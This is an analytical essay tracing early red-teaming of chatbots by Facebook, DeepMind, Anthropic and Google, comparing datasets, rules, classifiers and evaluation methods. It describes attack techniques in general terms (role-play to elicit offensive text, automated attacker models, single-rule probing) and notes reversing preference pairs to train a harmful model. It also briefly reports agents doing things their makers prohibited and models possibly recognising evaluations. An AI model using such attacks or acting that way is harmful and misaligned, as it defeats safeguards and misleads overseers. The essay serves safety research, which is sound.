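The reviewers also tagged each conversation with up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Among these five, attacks seeking unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler. Across the whole dataset, requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

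BAD's labels covered offensive content, so they would miss a polite answer that helps someone cheat. Anthropic let attackers decide what counted as harmful, which made the scores noisier but let the red team find problems that nobody had listed beforehand. Reviewers used the tag "Other" often enough to convince Ganguli and colleagues that no fixed list would be complete.

The attacks still left large gaps. Nobody asked for malicious software, although the models' training data included computer code. The researchers themselves found that the RLHF chatbot would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset contains no such attacks. Naming these possibilities in the instructions might have led to more varied attacks, but it could also have steered everyone towards the same ones.

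### Size compared with BAD

Anthropic's dataset has 38,961 conversations, about 6.7 times as many as BAD's 5,784. Ganguli and colleagues exaggerate when they describe it as an order of magnitude larger.

The difference is smaller when counted in messages. BAD has 78,874 messages, an average of 13.6 per conversation. The paper gives no total for Anthropic's dataset, but most of its conversations have one to four exchanges, each made up of a worker's message and a reply. If the average is two or three exchanges, the dataset has about 156,000 to 234,000 messages, two to three times as many as BAD. The conversations would have to average about ten exchanges for it to have ten times as many.

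The number of conversations matters more for studying different ways to begin an attack, and Anthropic's dataset clearly has more of them. BAD has an advantage for training a classifier on single replies because people labelled every message as safe or unsafe, whereas Anthropic's transcripts have one human rating for the whole conversation. Ganguli and colleagues thought their attacks were more varied than BAD's but had not measured this.

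The claim about the chatbots is accurate. The largest one in Anthropic's experiment had 52 billion parameters, 19 times as many as BlenderBot. Ganguli and colleagues also knew of no other public set of attacks on a chatbot trained with RLHF to be safe.

### The decision to release the data

The paper lists reasons for and against publication. One reason to publish was that other researchers could use the attacks to build safety classifiers, develop automatic red teaming and study how chatbots fail. The release of BAD had set a precedent, and that dataset seemed to be widely used. The new data would also be hard for others to reproduce, because the workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Ganguli and colleagues also wanted to encourage openness in general, because companies have good reason to hide embarrassing conversations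 with their own products.

The most serious argument against release was that someone could use the data to train a harmful chatbot. This would be simple with the comparisons that Bai and colleagues used, because swapping the two replies in every pair would teach a preference model to reward harm. The transcripts might also reveal weaknesses in chatbots already in use, upset readers, or give Anthropic bad publicity.

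Personal information was another risk, and the researchers found 916 attacks that tried to obtain it. Some of the addresses the chatbots gave were made up, but other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to check. Anthropic therefore removed every conversation that a program flagged as possibly containing personal information, but warned that some might remain.

Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies deploying language models, who generally favoured releasing the dataset. The team decided that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, although they would have preferred to discuss the question in a neutral forum. They did not release the preference model that had produced the harmlessness scores.

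Releasing the transcripts seems reasonable for chatbots of that time. The paper mentions an independent researcher who trained a model on hateful posts from 4chan in June 2022. The case shows that the danger of someone deliberately building a harmful model was real, but also that withholding these transcripts would have done little to prevent it. The argument for release would be weaker for a more capable chatbot that answered dangerous questions correctly. Ganguli and colleagues expected red teaming to uncover worse harms as systems improved.

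### Later use of the data

Anthropic soon relied less on workers' judgments of harm. For *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, it still used people's choices to train a chatbot to be helpful, but got the feedback on harmlessness from an AI model. For comparison, it trained other chatbots on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Anthropic released the earlier comparisons in the same public repository as the attack transcripts, as part of a collection usually called Helpful and Harmless. By late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the collection and developers had used it to train over 200 models, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) took some of its safety training data from the collection's 42,547 red-team comparisons.

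To examine what could be learned from those comparisons, Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the replies that workers had implicitly marked as less harmful, about 4,200 conversations. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the other reply was worse.

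The auditors devised the categories and applied them themselves, so another team might have found different shares. But the problem follows from the design, because a preference model learns which of two replies is worse, and a chatbot that rarely replies well under attack produces few pairs containing a good reply. The audit also suggests another reason the chatbots were evasive. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their data lacked sophisticated answers, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that it often contained useless ones instead.

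The same audit found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. The auditors trained three older language models on versions of the data, and the resulting models could be more or less overcautious depending on which group a question mentioned. A chatbot can evidently learn to associate a group's name with danger when attackers mention that group far more often than ordinary users do.

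Developers of newer safety tools often replace old labels instead of trusting them. For *DT-Guard* (2026), researchers gathered 1.9 million examples from public safety datasets, had a language model relabel them and compared the new labels with the originals. They kept 58% of the examples after further checks.

The attack transcripts have also influenced how others design tests. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a set of safety tests in Albanian, names Anthropic's and DeepMind's studies as the foundations of its method. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 took their list of harms from an existing source. Those sources include Anthropic's attacks, BAD and Facebook's 2019 data. Anthropic's dataset is an odd source for a list of harms because its makers deliberately left harm undefined, and its topic tags cover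 only 1,000 of the attacks.

Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. To see how much this mattered, Wan and colleagues used eight common evaluation methods to score 1,040 replies from two chatbots under the same automatic attack. A human annotator found that the attack had succeeded on 4.2% of the replies from one chatbot and 5.0% from the other. The automatic methods' estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first chatbot appeared more vulnerable under one classifier, though not by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple tests, and the second appeared more vulnerable under another.

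Some of these differences were errors, such as a tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others arose because success could mean either that the chatbot did what the attacker asked or that its answer could cause harm. A joke in response to a request for fake news might meet the first standard but not the second. Anthropic asked its workers how well they had made the assistant say something bad, which left each worker to choose between the two standards. That probably explains some of their disagreement with the reviewers.

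The success rate also depends on the cutoff between success and failure. When a language model rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Turning Anthropic's ratings from 0 to 4 into a single success rate also requires a cutoff. Ganguli and colleagues at least reported theirs and measured how far people agreed. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, checking an automatic evaluator against a sample of human labels and, for comparisons, considering more than one evaluator. They do not treat their own reference labels as the truth, because the labels came from one person.

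In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, practitioners who built attack datasets also said it was often hard to decide whether an output was harmful. One of them used three separate evaluators to make his results more reliable.

Anthropic's workers compared two items at every step, which may be easier than grading one. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text with five levels of risk, used comparisons to check its labels because the boundaries between neighbouring levels were subtle. Three annotators each looked at 500 pairs and decided which item was riskier, or whether the risk was the same.

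## Sparrow and the probing of single rules, September 2022

DeepMind set a written standard for Sparrow, a chatbot it announced on 22 September 2022, whereas Anthropic had left each worker to decide what counted as harmful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 rules for the chatbot and a task in which people tried to make it break them one at a time.

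The rules covered threats, insults, stereotypes, medical, legal and financial advice, and pretending to be human, among other things. The researchers drew on earlier studies of harmful language and consulted experts, but DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the post that announced Sparrow, describes the list as preliminary. Sparrow was a further-trained version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It could search the web and quote what it found, and the search results may have led it to break some rules.

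### One rule at a time

Glaese and colleagues call the task adversarial probing. A paid rater read one rule, then talked with the chatbot and tried to get it to break that rule. Afterwards the rater judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a scale that included an unsure option. For analysis, the researchers dropped the unsure answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow".

Each conversation therefore produced a dialogue, a rule and a verdict. Anthropic's workers had chosen their own topics, which left gaps, whereas DeepMind could assign the rules for which it lacked data. DeepMind's attackers still judged their own success, as Anthropic's had, but they answered a narrower question. Deciding whether a chatbot gave financial advice is easier than deciding how bad its behaviour was. Some verdicts were still difficult, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their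 rules were ambiguous.

Raters could skip any task or rule without penalty, and DeepMind limited how much data it collected on sensitive subjects. It also surveyed the raters' well-being, and its policy was to pay them at least the local living wage. The researchers later gave the limits on sensitive data as one reason that Sparrow remained weak on some rules.

### A classifier that reads the rule

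The researchers used the raters' verdicts to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and outputs the probability that the chatbot broke that rule at any point in the dialogue. They built it from Chinchilla by putting the dialogue and the rule in a prompt and training the model to answer "Yes" or "No" as the raters had.

Facebook's safety classifiers learned a single definition of "unsafe" from their labels. The rule reward model handles every rule on the list, and what it learns from one rule may help with a similar one. Checking extra rules takes little extra computation, because the model can share most of the work of processing the dialogue across rules. In principle, a developer could also give it a rule it had never seen, though it would probably be more reliable on familiar ones.

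Sparrow used this model together with a separate preference model to choose among eight drafts of each reply, a form of rejection sampling that Glaese and colleagues call reranking. The combined score was

e^P / (e^P + e^M) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

where P is the reply's preference score, M is the average preference score on a validation set, and each q is the probability that the chatbot followed one of the n rules. (The paper elsewhere defines the rule model's output as the probability of a breach, so q is presumably 1 minus that output.) The first part of the formula is 0.5 for a reply of average appeal and about 0.73 for one that scores 1 higher. The second part is the geometric mean of the q values.

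Suppose there are three rules. Draft A has a preference score 1 above average, but only a 20% chance of following one rule and a 95% chance of following each of the other two. Its combined score is 0.73 × 0.57, or about 0.41. Draft B has an average preference score and a 95% chance of following each rule, so its combined score is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, and Sparrow would show it instead of Draft A.

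A longer list of rules weakens this protection. With 18 rules, the number that raters probed in the main evaluation, the same likely breach would give A a geometric mean of 0.87 and a combined score of 0.64, so Sparrow would show A. Even if the rule model gave the breach a 99% probability, A would still win with about 0.54. Taking the nth root stops scores from shrinking as developers add rules, but it also lets a popular reply win despite one almost certain breach. Using the lowest q instead of the geometric mean would have avoided this.

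During RLHF, the reward for each of Sparrow's replies was instead its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, along with automatic rewards for valid and concise text. Averaging also weakens the effect of a single breach when there are many rules, but the researchers first rescaled the preference and rule scores to have a similar spread, which would have made small differences in the rule score count for more.

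### Attacks in the training conversations

Glaese and colleagues included hostile conversations among those Sparrow replied to during RLHF. They started with a dataset of ordinary questions and added conversations between people and chatbots, including adversarial probes. They cut these conversations off at random points for Sparrow to continue. They also used Chinchilla as a red LM, prompting it to write adversarial questions with the zero-shot method that Perez and colleagues had published in February.

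Sparrow then extended these conversations by playing both the user and the chatbot. If a new message was valid and scored well enough, the program added it to the conversation and saved the result for use in a later round, so one hostile question could develop into an exchange of up to 12 messages. The rule rewards applied only to the messages Sparrow wrote as the chatbot.

The probes also supplied examples of good behaviour. Before RLHF, the researchers trained Sparrow to imitate replies from probes that raters had judged at least good and in which the chatbot had broken no rule. Anthropic's red-team comparisons had mostly lacked good answers of this kind.

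Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of Chinchilla, without search or reranking, to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the rule rewards. The version that learned only from preference rewards became much more popular with raters but broke more rules. Adding the attacks to its training conversations reduced the number of breaches, and so did adding the rule rewards. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and raters still clearly preferred it to Chinchilla with only a prompt. The researchers give the rates only in a chart.

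It makes sense that the two methods worked well together, because the rule model can penalise a breach only when the chatbot commits one, and a chatbot that receives only polite questions probably won't do so often. Attacks give the chatbot more opportunities to learn from the penalty. The experiment combined human attacks with machine-written questions, though, so it doesn't show how much the red LM contributed.

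### Results under attack

In the main evaluation, raters got the finished Sparrow to break a rule in 8% of probes. DeepMind reported that its original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often.

This comparison is better controlled than those in some earlier projects. Raters rotated among the systems, so the results should depend less on which system faced the most skilled attackers. They also attacked Sparrow live, whereas Facebook had tested its BAD-trained system on stored attacks.

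The 8% is less informative by itself, because it depends on the attackers' skill and on which rules they probed. It also isn't comparable with the 5.6% of replies that were unsafe in Facebook's test. DeepMind's figure is for whole conversations, which give an attacker several chances, and the two laboratories defined failure differently.

Sparrow also did best in the preference tests, so it had not become safe by refusing to answer everything. But those tests, like Facebook's, could miss evasiveness on sensitive subjects, because they began with information-seeking questions, half of which the researchers had filtered to remove toxic content.

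Training reduced breaches of most rules, but Glaese and colleagues found no improvement on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. They suggest that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a medical answer or even a stereotype, because the researchers had not blocked forums. To protect raters, they had also collected less data for these rules. Many of the people whose choices trained the preference model had never done the probing or rule-rating tasks, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule.

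The shortage of data is a weak explanation for medical and legal advice, because the paper lists more than 1,000 ratings for each. The other two explanations seem more plausible. A rater who didn't know the rule might well prefer a confident medical answer with a source beside it, and the preference model would learn to score such answers highly. The reranking formula could have added to the problem by letting a high preference score outweigh one likely rule violation, but the published results don't test any of these explanations separately.

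### Specific rules compared with a general one

Glaese and colleagues collected another 1,078 dialogues to find out whether specific rules were better than a single broad one. Raters tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule in 538 of the dialogues and a general rule in the other 540. The general rule began "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", and its instructions listed the specific rules as examples, as Google had done for its chatbot LaMDA.

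All the raters attacked a prompted version of Chinchilla. The researchers chose at random between the usual prompt and a less safe one that made breaches easier to obtain. Raters then checked the dialogues against every rule, including the general one. Two people judged each rule independently. To avoid fatigue, no one judged more than five rules for the same dialogue.

Raters assigned a specific rule were more likely to make Sparrow break it than raters who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which raters seldom thought of when targeting harm in general, even though it was on the list in front of them.

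Raters also agreed more about specific rules than about the general rule. To compare the two on the same dialogues, the researchers merged the specific judgments into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of the rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46).

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the wording of the rules may not be the only cause. The merged verdict combines many judgments about each dialogue, which can make it more reliable than a general verdict based on one question. Facebook's raters had also reached 0.53 on BAD when they looked for offensive content in general. Because the material was different, the match is only weak evidence that the word "harmful" was unusually vague.

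Later developers have defined their labels in more detail. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of harm, and the one on harassment is more than 300 lines long. Each rule in these documents settles a borderline case, so the label depends on the text rather than the annotator's own views.

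### Specific and general classifiers

Glaese and colleagues also compared the rule reward model with a general safety classifier. They measured each by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random dialogue with a breach higher than a random dialogue without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUC does not require a cutoff between safe and unsafe.

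The researchers trained both classifiers on 70% of the 538 dialogues from the specific-rule group and tested them on the rest. The task was to predict whether a dialogue contained any breach, meaning that at least one of the two raters had marked one. The general classifier gave each dialogue a single score. The rule reward model gave a probability of a breach for each rule, and the researchers used the highest as its prediction.

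| Share of training data | General classifier, AUC | Rule reward model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The rule reward model did better with half the training dialogues than the general classifier did with all of them. Needing fewer dialogues helps when collecting them could upset the people who have to provoke them.

But the two classifiers differed in more than their use of rules. The rule reward model answered a written question, which is close to what a language model already does, while the general classifier used an added output layer to produce its score. The rule reward model was also trained on judgments about individual rules, while the general classifier had only one label per dialogue. Labelling rules individually required many more human judgments, and Glaese and colleagues note that they did not normally check every dialogue against every rule.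 Their method reduced the number of conversations needed, but not necessarily the total work. The test set had only about 160 dialogues, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Harms outside the rules

In at least 19 dialogues, attacking the general rule helped raters find harms that none of the specific rules covered. The researchers had identified 36 candidates, and an author confirmed 19. The harms all involved misinformation or information that could be dangerous to reveal.

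Glaese and colleagues say that these 19 came from 566 dialogues attacking the general rule, but they give 540 for that group in the main comparison. The lower number is correct for the comparison, since 538 and 540 add up to 1,078. They do not explain the other 26 dialogues, which they may have included only in the search for new harms. The difference hardly affects the result, because 19 is about 3.5% of 540 and 3.4% of 566.

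Roughly one general attack in 30 therefore exposed a gap in the list of rules, much as Anthropic's reviewers had repeatedly needed the tag "Other". It would be sensible to have most attackers probe specific rules and a smaller number look for anything harmful, then write new rules for whatever they find.

Other harms show up only across many conversations. A chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues tested for this kind of bias with large sets of questions. A model scored 1 if its answers always reinforced stereotypes, −1 if they always challenged them, and 0 if they did each equally often.

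After RLHF, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on the Winogender test. On ambiguous questions from the BBQ test, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. These increases are small, but they show that a chatbot can become more biased overall while learning to follow rules about individual replies, a change that probing one conversation at a time would not have revealed.

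### Written rules in 2025 and 2026

Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's researchers, expected the list of rules to grow. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*, he predicted a hierarchy of high-level rules with a lot of detail about particular cases. Tests for newer safety classifiers have a similar structure. *SafePyramid* (2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 written policies. The harder policies include exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make an otherwise acceptable reply a violation.

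Written criteria have also proved useful in training, but models can exploit them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on checklists significantly outperformed training on a single overall rating, which is consistent with Sparrow's results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that models learn to pad their answers to satisfy criteria such as completeness.

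*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' models with the companies' published standards, using Sparrow's 23 rules in place of a Google standard. Each company's model judged its own answers, and compliance was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The Google figure is hard to interpret because DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules for a research prototype, and Google may never have trained the tested model to follow them. The audit also found a problem with literal judging. Models failed an OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm because they explained how to perform CPR, when the rule called for generic advice.

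Newer models generally follow their makers' documents more closely. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance with OpenAI's document rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, though the prompts were not adversarial. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a test closer to Sparrow's, in which an automatic attacker used multi-turn conversations to test about 200 separate requirements from each company's document. Violations fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers could not tell whether training on the documents caused the improvement, or whether the models had recognised they were being tested. Results vary much more for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*,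 the share of runs in which an agent did something its own maker prohibited ranged from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

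## What the later projects took from the earlier ones

The table compares the five projects.

| Project | Attackers | Target | Who judges harm | Use in training | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Crowdworkers | A safety classifier | The attacker | The next safety classifier | Messages, replies and two classifiers |
| Facebook, 2020 (BAD) | Crowdworkers | Several chatbots | The attacker and three other workers | A classifier that screens chatbots | 5,784 labelled conversations |
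| DeepMind, February 2022 | A language model | The prompted Gopher chatbot | A classifier trained on BAD | The attacking model | Sample questions and answers |
| Anthropic, August 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Twelve chatbots of four types | The attacker, with reviewers for 1,000 conversations | A preference model, then chatbots | 38,961 attacks with ratings |
| DeepMind, September 2022 (Sparrow) | Paid raters, plus a language model during training | Sparrow and related chatbots | The attacker, for one written rule | A rule reward model, then Sparrow | The rules and sample conversations |

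Reused data is the best evidence that one project borrowed from another, followed by a plain statement from the researchers that they built on earlier work. Citations and shared authors are weaker evidence, because they show only that a group knew about an earlier project or could easily have heard of it. Similar entries in the table don't prove borrowing either.

### Reused material

In DeepMind's first project, Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on BAD's labels, compared the red LM with BAD's human attackers, turned some of BAD's questions into templates and put some of its conversations into the red LM's prompts.

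The researchers turned 20 borrowed questions into 100,000 different templates by showing the red LM five of the questions at a time and having it continue the list. The 85 borrowed conversations gave the red LM examples of very successful human attackers. Each had at least seven offensive chatbot replies. BAD's conversations normally had only seven chatbot replies, so in most of the 85 the chatbot must have been offensive from beginning to end.

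The classifier was the most important of the four, because the red LM's rewards depended on it. DeepMind's automatic attacker therefore relied on a standard of offensiveness set by Facebook's English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States.

Perez and colleagues say that their approach does not rely on handwritten test cases. That is true of the zero-shot questions, but the classifier that judged the answers was trained on tens of thousands of human-labelled messages, about half of which people had written while attacking chatbots.

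DeepMind's reuse of BAD doesn't show that it got the idea of an automatic attacker from Facebook. Perez and colleagues designed their method to work with many kinds of classifier. They report poor accuracy from classifiers that ignored the earlier messages in a conversation, such as Perspective API, a public service that scores text for toxicity. BAD met a practical need because it labeled messages in context. Another dataset with such labels might have worked as well, if one had existed.

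At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used BAD more narrowly, only to test their preference models. Anthropic's researchers were therefore working with the dataset by April 2022, but this doesn't show that it influenced how they collected their attacks.

Facebook also reused its own material. Xu and colleagues trained their new classifiers partly on the 2019 messages and used the same structure as the 2019 classifier. DeepMind trained its classifier only on BAD, so it did not use the 2019 data directly.

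### Stated debts

The best-documented link is between the 2019 project and the later work by Xu and colleagues. The two projects share data and authors, and Xu and colleagues describe the earlier attacks on a classifier, say that they will "generalize this approach" to chatbots, and print a diagram of the two methods side by side. They also say that earlier work had not applied the procedure to conversations with the chatbots themselves, a gap they wanted to fill.

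Glaese and colleagues say in the introduction to DeepMind's Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, that their work on single rules extends earlier methods of probing. They cite BAD as an example of methods that only label behaviour safe or unsafe, and Anthropic's papers of 2021 and April 2022 as examples that use broad notions of harm.

A later passage about adversarial probing says that the approach "extends ideas from" Xu and others, but cites the wrong paper. The cited paper is by Albert Xu and colleagues, who warn that detoxifying language models can marginalise minority voices. The BAD paper, by Jing Xu and colleagues, is also from 2021 and is the next entry in the reference list. This is almost certainly a slip, because the introduction cites the BAD paper for the same idea.

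BAD's workers in effect tried to make the chatbot break one very broad rule, that it should not say anything unsafe. Sparrow extended this approach by having raters target one of many narrower rules. DeepMind's comparison between specific rules and a general one was therefore also a rough test of what Sparrow had added.

Glaese and colleagues also acknowledge using the zero-shot method from DeepMind's February paper to generate some of the hostile questions in Sparrow's training, and borrowing Anthropic's division of good behaviour into helpful, honest and harmless. They replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They did not copy Anthropic's prompt, and they point out that theirs, unlike Anthropic's, included examples of the chatbot declining to answer to avoid harm.

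It is less clear what Anthropic took from earlier projects for its own attacks. Ganguli and colleagues call BAD and Google's LaMDA the work most similar to theirs, apart from Anthropic's earlier papers. They also say they gave workers a short list of example topics, "similar to" BAD. But they do not say they modelled the list on Facebook's, and they may have noticed the similarity only after designing the experiment.

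For the 20 topic tags that reviewers later applied, they drew on other sources: published lists of the harms of language models, the technology industry's content moderation guidelines, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset.

The influence of earlier work is clearer in the decision to publish the attacks, because Ganguli and colleagues cite the release of BAD as a precedent. But they had several other reasons and might have released their attacks anyway.

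Anthropic's researchers also describe their work as "heavily inspired by" earlier adversarial testing of systems that classify text. This is stronger than "similar to", but it refers to about a dozen papers, including the one on Facebook's 2019 project. That project probably had some influence, but the description doesn't identify any feature that Anthropic took from it.

Ganguli and colleagues say that they conducted their red teaming "in isolation", but the rest of their paper shows that Anthropic knew about the earlier projects. In context, they are complaining that AI developers had no shared forum for working out how to recruit attackers, protect them and judge their success.

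### Citations

A citation proves only that the authors knew about a paper by the time they finished writing. They may have read it before designing their experiment, or found it months later while writing the related work section. Researchers also cite papers to disagree with them, to show that a problem exists, or to point out what is new in their own work.

Both DeepMind papers cite Facebook's 2019 project, but neither citation suggests that the project shaped their methods. Perez and colleagues list it among work that relied on people to write test cases, the practice they wanted to supplement. Glaese and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models can produce harmful language. The project is an odd source for that claim, because crowdworkers wrote all of its offensive messages.

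Bai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the test data and as an example of research on reducing harm. But they single out LaMDA and InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained with human feedback, as particularly similar to their own project. In their main description of the red-team task, they do not credit either Facebook project as the basis for it.

Missing citations are also weak evidence. Askell and colleagues cite neither the 2019 project nor BAD, but they do cite a 2021 paper on chatbots that search the internet, which Jason Weston co-wrote, so the Anthropic researchers knew at least some of the work by Facebook's dialogue group. Their paper was mostly about prompts and preference models, so they had little reason to cite earlier attacks on chatbots, even if they had read about them.

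Glaese and colleagues, who developed the chatbot Sparrow at DeepMind, do not cite Anthropic's red-teaming paper, which came out a month before theirs, but they thank its first author, Deep Ganguli, for comments on their draft. This shows that researchers at the two laboratories were in contact. It is not good evidence that Ganguli influenced Sparrow's design, since DeepMind had presumably trained and tested the chatbot before there was a draft to comment on.

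### Shared authors

Emily Dinan and Jason Weston worked on both Facebook projects. Dinan was first author in 2019 and was named last on both papers on BAD. Their involvement adds little to the other evidence that the later project drew on the earlier one, but it does explain how the ideas were passed on.

Four people worked on both DeepMind projects: Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese, John Aslanides and Geoffrey Irving. In the February project, Glaese, McAleese and Aslanides helped write the code that trained the red LM to earn high scores from a classifier. The same three then designed Sparrow's rule reward model and helped design the training that used its scores. Irving supervised the first project and was one of three supervisors of the second.

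The technical details also match:

- Both projects used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic.
- Both kept the bottom 64 of the language model's 80 layers fixed and trained only the top 16, which saved memory.
- Both turned a language model into a judge by instruction tuning, in which the model learns to carry out a task described in words.
- Both papers explain the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a way to prevent "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation".

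Any one of these could reflect common practice at DeepMind. Taken together, and given that three people worked on both projects, they make it very likely that Sparrow's training grew out of the code or experience from the red LM, although Glaese and colleagues do not say so. If it did, DeepMind used much the same setup first to train an attacker and then to train a chatbot to withstand attacks.

Among the five projects, only Ethan Perez co-wrote both a DeepMind paper and an Anthropic paper. In February 2022 he gave his affiliations as DeepMind and New York University, and by August he was a co-author of Anthropic's paper. Neither paper gives the date of his move. He did not co-write the Sparrow paper, so DeepMind's continued use of his zero-shot method is probably due more to the four colleagues who worked on both DeepMind projects.

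The published record contains no evidence that Perez brought red teaming to Anthropic. He led the research and the experiments at DeepMind. In Anthropic's paper, Ganguli and colleagues credit him and Sam Bowman with "significant contributions to the framing and presentation of the paper", and name six other people as having designed and run the experiments. Anthropic had also begun collecting attacks in November 2021, before DeepMind published its paper. Perez may well have influenced how Anthropic described its work and related it to automatic attacks, and he may also have given advice that nobody recorded.

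Perez also had earlier connections to Facebook's researchers. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper with Weston, Douwe Kiela and others on finding evidence that persuades question-answering models. It appeared in the same conference proceedings as Facebook's paper on attacking a safety classifier. Kiela later worked with Dinan and Weston on adversarial data for a different language task, and Perez and colleagues thank him in the DeepMind paper. Perez and Weston also helped create ELI5, the dataset that supplied many of Sparrow's ordinary questions.

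Given these connections, Perez probably knew Facebook's work well, but they don't show that he was ever employed there. DeepMind could have used BAD without them, since anyone could download it.

Irving's earlier work connects DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper with Amanda Askell on why AI safety needs social scientists. The same year, he co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* with Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and others. Perez and colleagues cite that paper as one source for their penalty on drift. Askell, Brown and Amodei also co-wrote Anthropic's red-teaming paper. The two laboratories therefore shared a source for some of their training methods, and neither needed to learn them from the other's attacks on chatbots.

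### The links, graded

In the table below, "shown" means that researchers reused material from the earlier work or said they had drawn on it. "Probable" means that several pieces of indirect evidence support a link. "Unsupported" means that the only evidence is a resemblance, a citation or personal contact, though the link could still be real.

| From | To | What may have passed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
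| Facebook, 2019 | BAD | Attack procedure, training data and classifier structure | Shown |
| BAD | DeepMind's red LM | Labels, human baseline, question templates and example conversations | Shown |
| BAD | Anthropic | Test data for preference models | Shown |
| BAD | Anthropic | A precedent for releasing attacks | Shown |
| BAD | Sparrow | Probing by people, narrowed to single rules | Shown |
| DeepMind's red LM | Sparrow | Zero-shot attack questions | Shown |
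| Anthropic's earlier papers | Sparrow | The division into helpful, honest and harmless | Shown |
| DeepMind's red LM | Sparrow | Reinforcement learning code or experience | Probable |
| BAD | Anthropic | Open-ended attacks with a short list of example topics | Probable |
| Facebook, 2019 | Anthropic | The general idea of adversarial testing | Probable |
| Facebook, 2019 | DeepMind's red LM | Any part of the method, except indirectly through BAD | Unsupported |
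| DeepMind's red LM | Anthropic | An attack method, through Perez | Unsupported |
| Anthropic's red-teaming paper | Sparrow | Any part of the design, through Ganguli's comments | Unsupported |

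## What may have arisen separately

Some features recur across the projects, although no document shows that one laboratory took them from another. Google's chatbot LaMDA is a useful comparison because its team worked on much the same problem at about the same time.

### Google's LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. To make them safer, Google collected about 8,000 conversations, averaging six exchanges each. In some sessions people chatted about anything they liked, in others they raised a sensitive topic, and in others they tried to provoke unsafe replies.

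The attackers had a description of what counted as unsafe. They looked for something provocative to say at every exchange and clicked a thumbs-down button whenever it worked. They stopped after five exchanges if they had succeeded by then, and otherwise could continue to ten. Thoppilan and colleagues mostly call these people crowdworkers, but the appendix also mentions employees and employee volunteers. The demographic figures cover 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, with some volunteers counted more than once.

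Three other people then judged each reply against 22 safety objectives, which Google had derived from its published AI principles. The objectives fall under three headings: risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. They cover topics such as financial advice, slurs and taking sides on political candidates. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of the three judges saw no violation. By that standard, 13.5% of the 48,348 replies were unsafe. That figure includes replies from the friendly conversations, so it isn't comparable with the share in BAD.

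Google used the labels to train LaMDA to rate its own replies. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the word "unsafe" and a 0 or 1, and the model learned to predict the digit. In use, LaMDA wrote several drafts, rated them and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then showed the remaining draft with the highest quality score. The rating took little extra computation, because the model had already processed the draft while writing it.

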